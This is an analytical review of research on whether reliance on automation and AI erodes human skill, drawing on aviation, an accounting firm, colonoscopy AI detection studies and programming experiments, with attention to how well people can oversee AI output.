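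Research on other tasks shows a similar difference. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned something and then stopped using it. The loss was close to zero immediately after training but averaged 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, enough to take a typical trainee down to about the level of the weakest tenth at the end of training. Performance declined more on cognitive tasks, which involve perceiving, problem solving or making decisions, than on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found greater losses on tasks with heavier cognitive demands, as well as on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as a preflight check.

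*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) gives the most precise estimates, based on 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. The analysis covers only procedures with a physical component. If purely mental skills fade faster, as the earlier work suggests, someone who checks contracts or code may lose skill faster than these estimates imply.

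An experienced overseer might also lose skill more slowly than these averages suggest. The people in such studies stop practising altogether, while an overseer still reads the AI's work. Of the results Arthur and colleagues analysed, 88% came from laboratories, where participants seldom have years of experience. Earlier reviews found that training well beyond basic proficiency is probably the best protection against forgetting, and a radiologist with twenty years of practice has had a great deal of it.

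Overseers probably keep more of their skill if they also work through the task mentally while they supervise. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the break, because they counted that as practice, and noted that mental rehearsal suits cognitive skills especially well. A lawyer who works out which clauses a contract needs before reading the AI's draft is getting this kind of practice. If she only skims the draft for anything odd, she is closer to the people who stopped practicing.

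### Why safer flying does not settle the question

Airline flying became much safer over the decades in which cockpit automation spread. Any harm from pilots losing skills was smaller than the combined benefits of automation and other improvements over the same period, including better engines, training and air traffic control. Given this record, simulator scores alone don't show that automation made flying more dangerous overall.

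The number of accidents depends on how often pilots need their skill as well as on how skilled they are, so the accident record does not show that individual pilots stayed as skilled as before. Suppose that ten flights in every million once ran into trouble that only good manual flying could resolve, and that pilots failed in one such case out of ten, causing one accident per million flights. If automation reduces the troubled flights to one per million while pilots become three times as likely to fail, the accident rate falls to 0.3 per million even though every pilot is worse at handling an emergency.

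The benefit in this made-up example depends on the machine preventing most emergencies. If ten flights per million still needed rescuing, the same loss of skill would triple the number of accidents. A good safety record in aviation should therefore give little reassurance to people overseeing an AI system that still makes frequent mistakes.

### Skill loss in an accounting firm

Pilots have to respond quickly and with their hands. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied accountants, whose work is more like reviewing contracts or code. The accountants worked at a firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 staff, which kept records of its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over several years, but the country's tax rules for this differ from its accounting rules. Small discrepancies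 can build up for years and are then hard to trace.

In 2008 the firm bought software that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports. It used ordinary rules and almost never made a mistake. The accountants remained legally responsible for the results but gradually stopped checking them. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant copied the software's answer. Another recalled, "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself".

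Managers replaced the software in 2015 with a general accounting system that could not do this work. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why figures did not match. The accountants had left out a step that the old software had performed automatically, and some had not known the step existed. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to correct the reports.

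Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a self-reinforcing loop. The work is tedious and difficult, so accountants hand it to the software. The software does it well, so they feel they no longer need to follow each step, keep up with tax law or examine the results. Without that effort their skills fade, which makes the work even harder to do by hand and gives them more reason to rely on the software.

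In a second loop, automation made the firm more efficient and caused no visible problems, so managers saw little reason to insist on training. They had appointed one accountant to stay up to date and teach the others, but outside courses were optional for everyone else, and no one tested what they knew. That accountant left soon after the firm decided to drop the software. The software also provided explanations of its calculations, but the staff rarely looked at them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature may even have encouraged reliance, because people felt they could always consult the explanations if they needed to.

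*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that one accountant had never managed fixed assets without the software and that an experienced colleague had forgotten how to do the work. Deskilling and never-skilling therefore produced the same problem in the same office, and the managers could not see either while the software was running.

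The case rests on interviews, most of them held after the event, and only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. No one measured the accountants' skills before or after. They may also have struggled partly because they had less help and more work. But their accounts agree, and the missing step is solid evidence that they no longer knew how to do the whole job. The study does not show that they missed more of the software's errors, because the software made so few. Their manager thought they would have been poorly placed to catch them. He thought one advantage of having to relearn the work was that staff could again tell whether a number made sense.

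### How lost skills return

People can usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time, as the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed with lists of syllables in the 1880s. A loss of skill may therefore be less serious than a single test without the automation suggests. Relearning can begin during the test itself. Tatel and Ackerman warn researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn while being tested, because an average over many attempts can hide how badly someone did at first. That first attempt matters most when an overseer gets only one chance to catch an error.

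Recovery was slow at the accounting firm. The staff studied tax law and the old software's manual, and exported its past reports to spreadsheets to work out how it had reached its figures. They solved example cases together in workshops and wrote instructions. Managers made outside training compulsory this time. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the firm dropped the software, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Some of the staff were learning parts of the work for the first time, and no one had noticed the problem for months, so this was not purely a case of relearning.

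The accountants had time to recover their skills. They also had help from the software's maker, which still understood the work, from their own highly proficient director, and from old records that showed what correct reports looked like. A firm whose senior staff had all learned the job with the software would have needed outside teachers. Pilots whose airspeed indicator fails can rely only on what they already know, and half the pilots in Casner's simulator needed at least four stall warnings to resolve the problem.

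## Do doctors who use AI detection get worse without it?

Colonoscopy is a better test of deskilling than flying or accounting, because records show what the doctors could do before automation arrived. Doctors pass a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining, and clinics record how often each search finds one. Many doctors now use software that draws a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp. Researchers can therefore compare how often the same doctors find polyps without the software before and after they get used to it.

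The polyps that matter most are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over several years. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each extra percentage point is associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination. It also reports that doctors miss 10 to 20% of adenomas, either because the adenoma never appears on the screen or because the doctor doesn't recognise it. Across 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, AI raised the detection rate by 20% and cut the share of missed adenomas by 55%, mostly by helping doctors find very small ones.

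The detection rate is an imperfect measure of skill because nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had. If one group of patients has fewer adenomas, the rate falls even when the doctors search just as carefully and skillfully as before.

### The decline in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

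Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma (the number of examinations with one divided by the number without) were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

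Each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had almost 28 years of experience. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI, and Tatel and Ackerman estimate that skills fade only gradually even when people stop practising altogether. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and others in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to draw a box may keep looking in the same way when it is off. Her patients would be worse off, but she might recover her performance by searching harder.

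van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining or judging which growths are dangerous. This is possible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

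### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier, although some of this work replaced screening examinations that the study did not count. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

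The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The analysis adjusted for both differences, but it could not adjust for unrecorded factors, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The first period also fell mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. The study had no similar centres without AI for comparison, so we can't tell how much the rate would have changed anyway.

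Budzyń and colleagues mention another possible explanation, regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. Regression could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it would explain the decline at all four centres only if they had all had an unusually good autumn.

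Among patients with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 1.91 before AI and 1.92 afterwards. If they had become less likely to spot any given adenoma, they should have found fewer in the patients who had several, so the steady average points weakly towards a change in the patients. But the margin of error is about a third of an adenoma either way, so a modest decline in vigilance is still possible.

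The results from days when the AI was on are harder to explain by a lack of effort on the other days. With the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), less than the 28.4% they had found on their own in the autumn. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken these doctors to about 34%. If they had tried less hard only when the AI was off, their results with it on should have been close to that. Either using the AI had made them search less carefully on both kinds of day, or the winter patients had fewer adenomas. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

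Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these numbers that many trials of AI exaggerate its benefit if using AI makes doctors worse when they work alone, because the doctors who examine the comparison patients without AI use it at other times. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing different facilities. It reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 US veterans' facilities that received the software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. Doctors with access to AI therefore did better than before it arrived, whatever happened to their unaided skill.

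When other doctors wrote to the journal about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to draw definitive conclusions. They called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Taking the AI away in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

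| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

All seven inexperienced doctors found more with the AI on. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced group's rate of 36.3% in the last phase mostly reflects a change in who did the work, not a lasting improvement. Three of the doctors with lower rates did only 56 examinations between them in that phase. If each doctor had done the same share as at the beginning, the group's rate would have been about 30%.

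Pedersen and colleagues observed no deskilling, but their data do not rule out a modest loss. The interval for the experienced doctors includes an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Any odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 fits both intervals and would mean a loss of roughly two to five percentage points for the experienced Norwegian doctors. If AI had the same effect in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this wide between the two studies' estimates about 7% of the time, by a rough calculation from the two intervals.

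To show that doctors lose nothing important, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, then collect enough data to rule it out. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the MASAI trial of AI in Swedish breast screening did this for cancers that appear between screening rounds. Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a rise of five percentage points. This required 688 examinations per phase in each group, but the inexperienced doctors did only 476 after the AI was removed.

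The Norwegian study may also have missed a loss of skill for reasons other than its size. Its experienced doctors found no more with AI than without it, and some disliked the sound it made. People who get little from a tool may never come to rely on it, so removing it is a weak test of dependence. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning. About 17 months separated their average examination before AI from their average examination after it, and improvement from ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some harm. Testing for this would require a similar group of doctors who spent those months without AI.

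The studies also counted different polyps. The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, confirmed in a laboratory, while the Norwegians counted polyps of any type that the doctor judged to be at least 5 millimetres across. AI helps most with smaller polyps, so if doctors had stopped looking for those, the Norwegian measure would show no decline and both sets of results could be right. In Poland too, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though they were too rare for this to be conclusive.

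Pedersen and colleagues have another explanation for the difference. They tested doctors after taking the AI away completely, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Dependence may therefore fade once the AI is gone, which would suggest a change in habits of attention more than a loss of skill. Even so, the dependence would persist in hospitals that keep using the software.

### Three years of use in Japan

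If regular use of AI suppresses unaided detection, the effect should also appear at other hospitals where doctors alternate between working with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, looked for this effect at a Japanese centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. Unaided detection did not decline over the three years. It improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI, and stayed about the same among the others.

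This is the best evidence against the idea that alternating with AI inevitably makes doctors worse. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53, more than in the Polish and Norwegian studies combined. But the study comes from a single centre, and the team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. A large gain from experience could hide a smaller loss from AI.

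*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the Japanese study, calls it "the first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. The editorial is also wrong to say that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, because all 19 doctors in the Polish study were veterans.

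### Doctors who learned with AI

The Polish doctors had practiced for decades without AI before they started using it. For trainees who start with AI, the greater worry is never-skilling, or failing to develop the skill in the first place. According to Calafiore, the editorial published with the American study warns that AI could become a crutch that hides trainees' weaknesses until they have to work without it.

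In the one study that followed such trainees into unaided work, however, those who had trained with AI found more lesions than those who had not. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors in Kraków, three trained with AI and three without. Training required at least 500 supervised examinations, and the study covered the first 1,000 that each doctor did afterwards without AI. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They found sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to overlook, in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%.

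Orzeszko and colleagues think the trainees learned from the frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors did spend about a minute longer on each inspection, although the times were missing for 38% of examinations. If the explanation is right, the trainees benefited from help that came while they were looking at the image. Experiments on movement gave some reason to worry about help given during an attempt, but they also found that beginners at complex tasks often benefit from more guidance.

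The result is encouraging but uncertain, because nobody assigned the trainees to the two groups at random and doctors differ greatly in how much they find. The seven inexperienced doctors in Norway had detection rates from 22% to 46% before they used AI. With only three people in each group, a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to which trainees were in each group. The 6,000 examinations make the estimate for these six doctors precise, but they are weak evidence about trainees in general.

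Randomised trials have not shown whether doctors who use AI detection get worse without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps these doctors detect more adenomas while they are using it. It identifies the effect on their later unaided work as the priority question for future research.

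*Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a small experiment in which 12 trainees learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, with computer-aided diagnosis or with an expert teacher. After training, the average score was 38 for those who had studied alone, 52 for the computer group and 54 for the expert group. A computer may therefore be a good substitute when no teacher is available. But these trainees used it as a teaching aid, and a tool that speeds up daily work may not have the same effect.

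### Evidence from other specialties

Most studies of AI in medical imaging measure how well doctors perform while they are using it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, AI raised the share of cancers caught from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior trainees and from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior trainees. These figures don't measure how well the trainees would do without the AI after a year of using it.

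The Swedish MASAI trial has the same limitation. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when doctors read the images in the usual way, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Patients clearly benefited, but radiologists in such a programme also read far fewer images, and the trial did not test how that affects their skill over the years.

Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 for studies of AI and diagnosis in any specialty. The Polish study is the review's only evidence that using AI harms doctors' later unaided performance. Sánchez selected studies by judgement and did not try to include them all, so there may be others. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their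 profession.

### Polyps the software misses

Among the errors doctors must catch when they use AI in colonoscopy are polyps the software fails to mark. The Polish and Norwegian studies both tested doctors' skill with the AI off, but neither measured whether doctors became worse at finding unmarked polyps while it was running. Their results with the AI on count marked and unmarked polyps together, so a doctor could miss more of the unmarked ones and still find more polyps in total.

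In the Japanese data, the group without AI had significantly higher detection rates for larger adenomas, high-grade adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) and invasive cancers. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found this worrying and suggested that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

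The Japanese researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small and that the patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. Their figures also weaken the warning. They report high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts are 79 and 72 in groups of equal size, so the percentages must be shares of the growths found, not of the patients examined. AI adds many small adenomas to the total, which lowers the high-grade share even if doctors find just as many high-grade adenomas.

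The difference in cancers, 31 in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it, is harder to dismiss, but a difference between the patients seems a more likely cause than the AI. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and it is hard to believe that experienced doctors overlooked half of them because the AI put a few boxes on the screen.

Sessile serrated lesions, a flat type of growth that can also lead to cancer, provide another indirect clue. In the 28 trials that Zhang and colleagues describe, AI made no significant difference to how often doctors found them. If the software made doctors careless about whatever it didn't mark, they should have found fewer of these lesions with it on. The American study of 334,000 examinations also found no association between having the software and detecting them. That is mildly reassuring, but these averages could combine a gain from lesions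 the software marked with a loss among those it missed. The Polish detection rate didn't include these lesions.

A direct test would use recorded examinations that include polyps the software fails to mark. Doctors would watch the recordings with the software running, once before they start using it at work and again, with a new set, after several months.

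## Does AI help make programmers worse at finding faults in code?

Programming is easier to study than colonoscopy in one respect, because a researcher can plant a fault in a program and know exactly what a reviewer should find. Some experiments test whether people learn less when an AI writes code for them, which could leave them less skilled for years. Others test whether people search less carefully when an AI has already checked the code, which can happen within minutes even if their skills are intact.

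### Learning a new library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used the language Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, in which a program runs other jobs while it waits for one to finish. The study came from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. All could read the instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find errors in code, say what a piece of code did, and explain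 the concepts behind Trio. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, participants knew that a quiz was coming, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010). A typical AI user therefore did about as well as someone at the edge of the bottom quarter of the other group. With 26 people in each group the estimate is rough, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. (The paper calls the gap 17%, and the company's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%.)

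The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the recorded times probably understate how much the assistant helped.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers moved to a different recruitment platform and watched screen recordings of the main study, so this problem is unlikely to have distorted the result.

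### Errors as practice

Shen and Tamkin attribute the AI group's lower scores mainly to running into fewer errors while working. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Many of these were typos, but others involved ideas that the quiz tested. For example, if a programmer calls an asynchronous function and leaves out the keyword "await", the function never runs and Python prints a warning. To fix this, she has to work out how these functions behave. Participants without AI ran into far more errors of this kind and resolved them on their own.

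The scores on different kinds of question fit this account. The gap was largest on debugging, which the group without AI had practised more, and smallest on reading code, which both groups had done. However, Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison in advance, and they did not control which errors each participant encountered. People without AI may have scored higher because they studied the instructions more closely. One participant who had the assistant admitted to getting "lazy" and reading the introduction to Trio less carefully than usual. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some AI users code with the same errors and asking them to fix it themselves.

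Participants who copied out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so extra typing does not seem to be what helped.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Results varied widely within the AI group, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, based on what participants asked the assistant to do.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
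|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI to fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

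The table doesn't establish that programmers who ask AI for explanations will learn as much as those who work without it, because the groups contain only two to seven people and the participants chose their own way of working. A programmer who already knows a similar library can ask only about concepts, while one who is lost may paste error messages into the chat until something works. The weakest programmers would then end up in the group that scored 24%, whatever effect the assistant had on their learning. Anthropic's summary also says that this part of the analysis does not establish cause. To find out whether the way people use AI affects how much they learn, researchers would have to assign the ways of working at random.

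### How far the result reaches

People took the quiz right after the task, so it measured how much they had learned, not how much they retained or whether they lost anything they already knew. The result is evidence of never-skilling for one library over one hour.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) tested what 55 computer science students remembered after writing code, then tested them again two days later. The students did three short tasks in C, some using ChatGPT and others using ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it afterwards, scoring 41% against 53% on ten questions. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, with no sign that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. But some questions were about details of the code each student had submitted, so part of the gap reflects memory of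 a particular solution rather than knowledge of C.

AI help does not always reduce learning. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier experiment in which AI help improved the code of beginners learning Python and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later. Nobody has yet established why AI help reduces learning in some cases and not others.

Of the 52 participants in the Trio experiment, 29 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less, according to the paper's table, although Anthropic's summary calls them "mostly junior". Scores were lower with AI at every level of experience. Never-skilling can affect senior staff too, because even an experienced programmer is a beginner with an unfamiliar tool. The experiment provides no evidence that participants became worse at checking the kinds of code they already knew.

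No one in the experiment reviewed AI-written code. Answering a debugging question is similar, but the programmer already knows that something is wrong. A reviewer usually has to decide whether there is a fault at all, and the quiz did not measure how often people would have reported faults in correct code.

Finally, the assistant was a chat tool that answered one request at a time. Agents in 2026 do much longer tasks, editing many files and running the code without waiting for instructions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because even writing a question to a chat assistant takes some thought.

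### Understanding code that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students didn't know they would be asked about the code afterwards.

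The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but their understanding of their code was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. They could inspect every edit before accepting it and read the agent's summary of what it had done, but this did not make up for not having written the code themselves.

Students answered questions about which elements their code contained, what a given part was for, and how the page would behave if that part changed. Agent users did worse on every type except the last. That exception matters for oversight because predicting what code will do is close to a reviewer's job, unlike remembering a function's name. There were few questions of each type, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

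Students then added features to their own pages without the agent. The agent users did about as well as the others, helped by starting with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse. That comparison is shaky, because a student who built a good page with only the chatbot was probably a stronger programmer than one who built an equally good page with the agent. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for scores on a background quiz, but twelve multiple-choice questions can't measure all of that difference.

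Balepur and colleagues distinguish between understanding one's own code and acquiring a general skill, and their experiment measured the first. An agent user who cannot explain her web page may still program as well as she did before she used the agent. Her problem is closer to lost situation awareness, like that of the programmer who was in a meeting while an agent made forty edits. She could regain that awareness by reading the code, if she had the time and knew the language.

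Students who let the agent's edits through by typing their next request averaged 62% on the comprehension questions, while those who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%. The groups had only six and seven people, and the careful reviewers also had higher background scores, so careful reviewing may not explain the difference. Even the careful reviewers understood less than the average chatbot user.

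A manager would have trouble seeing any of this in the finished product, because weaker programmers using the agent submitted pages as good as those of stronger ones, although they understood them less. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) reports a similar mismatch among ten experienced developers who used an agent on an unfamiliar program. One developer could not explain code that passed most of the tests, while another gave a good explanation of code that failed most of them. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its own work tended to spend the least time testing it themselves. Ten people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result suggests that people can ask the agent to check its work instead of checking it themselves.

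### Reviewing code after an AI has reviewed it

Before programmers add a change to a shared program, a colleague usually reviews it, and many teams now have an AI review it as well. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how reading an AI's comments first affects human reviewers. They planted 48 faults, ranging from duplicated code to serious bugs, in 12 short programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers with an average of 11 years' experience. A third of the reviews started from scratch and a third from a review by GPT-4. For the remaining third, the researchers wrote a starting review that listed every planted fault and presented it as the work of an AI.

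Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the problems it raised, but they found no more of the planted faults than developers working alone, with a median of 50% in both groups. GPT-4 had already pointed out 42% of the faults on average, so the developers added very little. If they had found the remaining faults at the same rate as developers working alone, they would have caught about half of the remaining 58%, for a total of roughly 70%. This estimate is rough, and the faults GPT-4 missed, such as a function that used base 8 when it was supposed to convert numbers to base 16, may have been harder for people too.

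When developers started from GPT-4's review, they also mostly commented on the places flagged in it. Their comments covered 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 across the reviews written from scratch. The AI's review did not save time either. Reviews took an average of 56 minutes with it and 42 without, although the times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant.

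The experiment had only 24 reviews of each kind, so it could have missed a substantial effect. The paper's figures are compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds that a developer would report a given fault. The evidence that developers' attention narrowed is clearer than the evidence that they didn't get better at finding faults.

This narrowing cannot be a loss of skill. Most of the developers did more than one kind of review, so many of the same people searched more narrowly when they started from a list than when they started from scratch. Any effect GPT-4's review had on them was immediate and did not stop them from reviewing another program normally.

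This effect may not be unique to AI. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fregnan and others found that reviewers were more likely to catch a bug when its file was listed first. In another experiment they describe, Spadini and others found that showing reviewers existing comments helped them catch certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have missed. Anything that directs a reviewer's attention to one place will probably help them find faults there, but may make them more likely to miss faults elsewhere.

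The balance therefore depends on how good the list is. Developers who received the complete list reported nearly all the planted faults because they kept the items on it. AI reviewers have come closer to producing such a list since 2024. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on real bugs from the history of software projects. The best one caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before adding the code to the main program, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. It had more trouble with bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. The test included only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't show what share of all bugs the AI would catch.

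A team with such a reviewer would probably let fewer bugs through than the developers in Tufano's experiment, even if its members searched just as narrowly. But the remaining bugs would be those that depend on how separate parts of a program fit together. A person has to know the program well to find these bugs, and Balepur's students knew their programs less well when an agent had written the code.

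An experiment with three short reviews cannot show whether years of narrow searching would weaken a reviewer's skill. Such a decline seems plausible, since someone who looks only at flagged lines gets little practice at searching the others. To find out, researchers would have to take the AI's comments away from people who had relied on them for months and compare their reviews with those of similar people who had worked without them.

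### How developers check agents at work

Developers who supervise agents at work face more code and more pressure to finish than the participants in these experiments. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, working out a plan with it and breaking the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and did most of their checking at the end, when they faced a large amount of code they had not written.

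Several developers said that this made reviewing harder. Because the code was unfamiliar, one spent "quite a bit of time" just trying to change a font size. Developers who asked the agent to fix a mistake had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Some still read every line, especially when the code was part of a larger system. Others skimmed function names and the agent's summary, or ran the same request through two agents and felt safer if the answers matched. Two agents can make the same mistake, so matching answers are weaker evidence of correct code than they seem.

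The developers also tended to trust the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit", but he could not tell good Go from bad. He deferred to the agent because he lacked the skill to judge its work. If he also learns little Go while the agent writes it, as Shen and Tamkin's result suggests he might, he will be no better able to judge the next feature.

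Mitchell and colleagues cite this research in arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. The interviews support the claim that people take shortcuts when they supervise agents, but they don't show that the developers had become less able to review code. Nobody tested the developers' ability, and a busy expert might take the same shortcuts on her first day.

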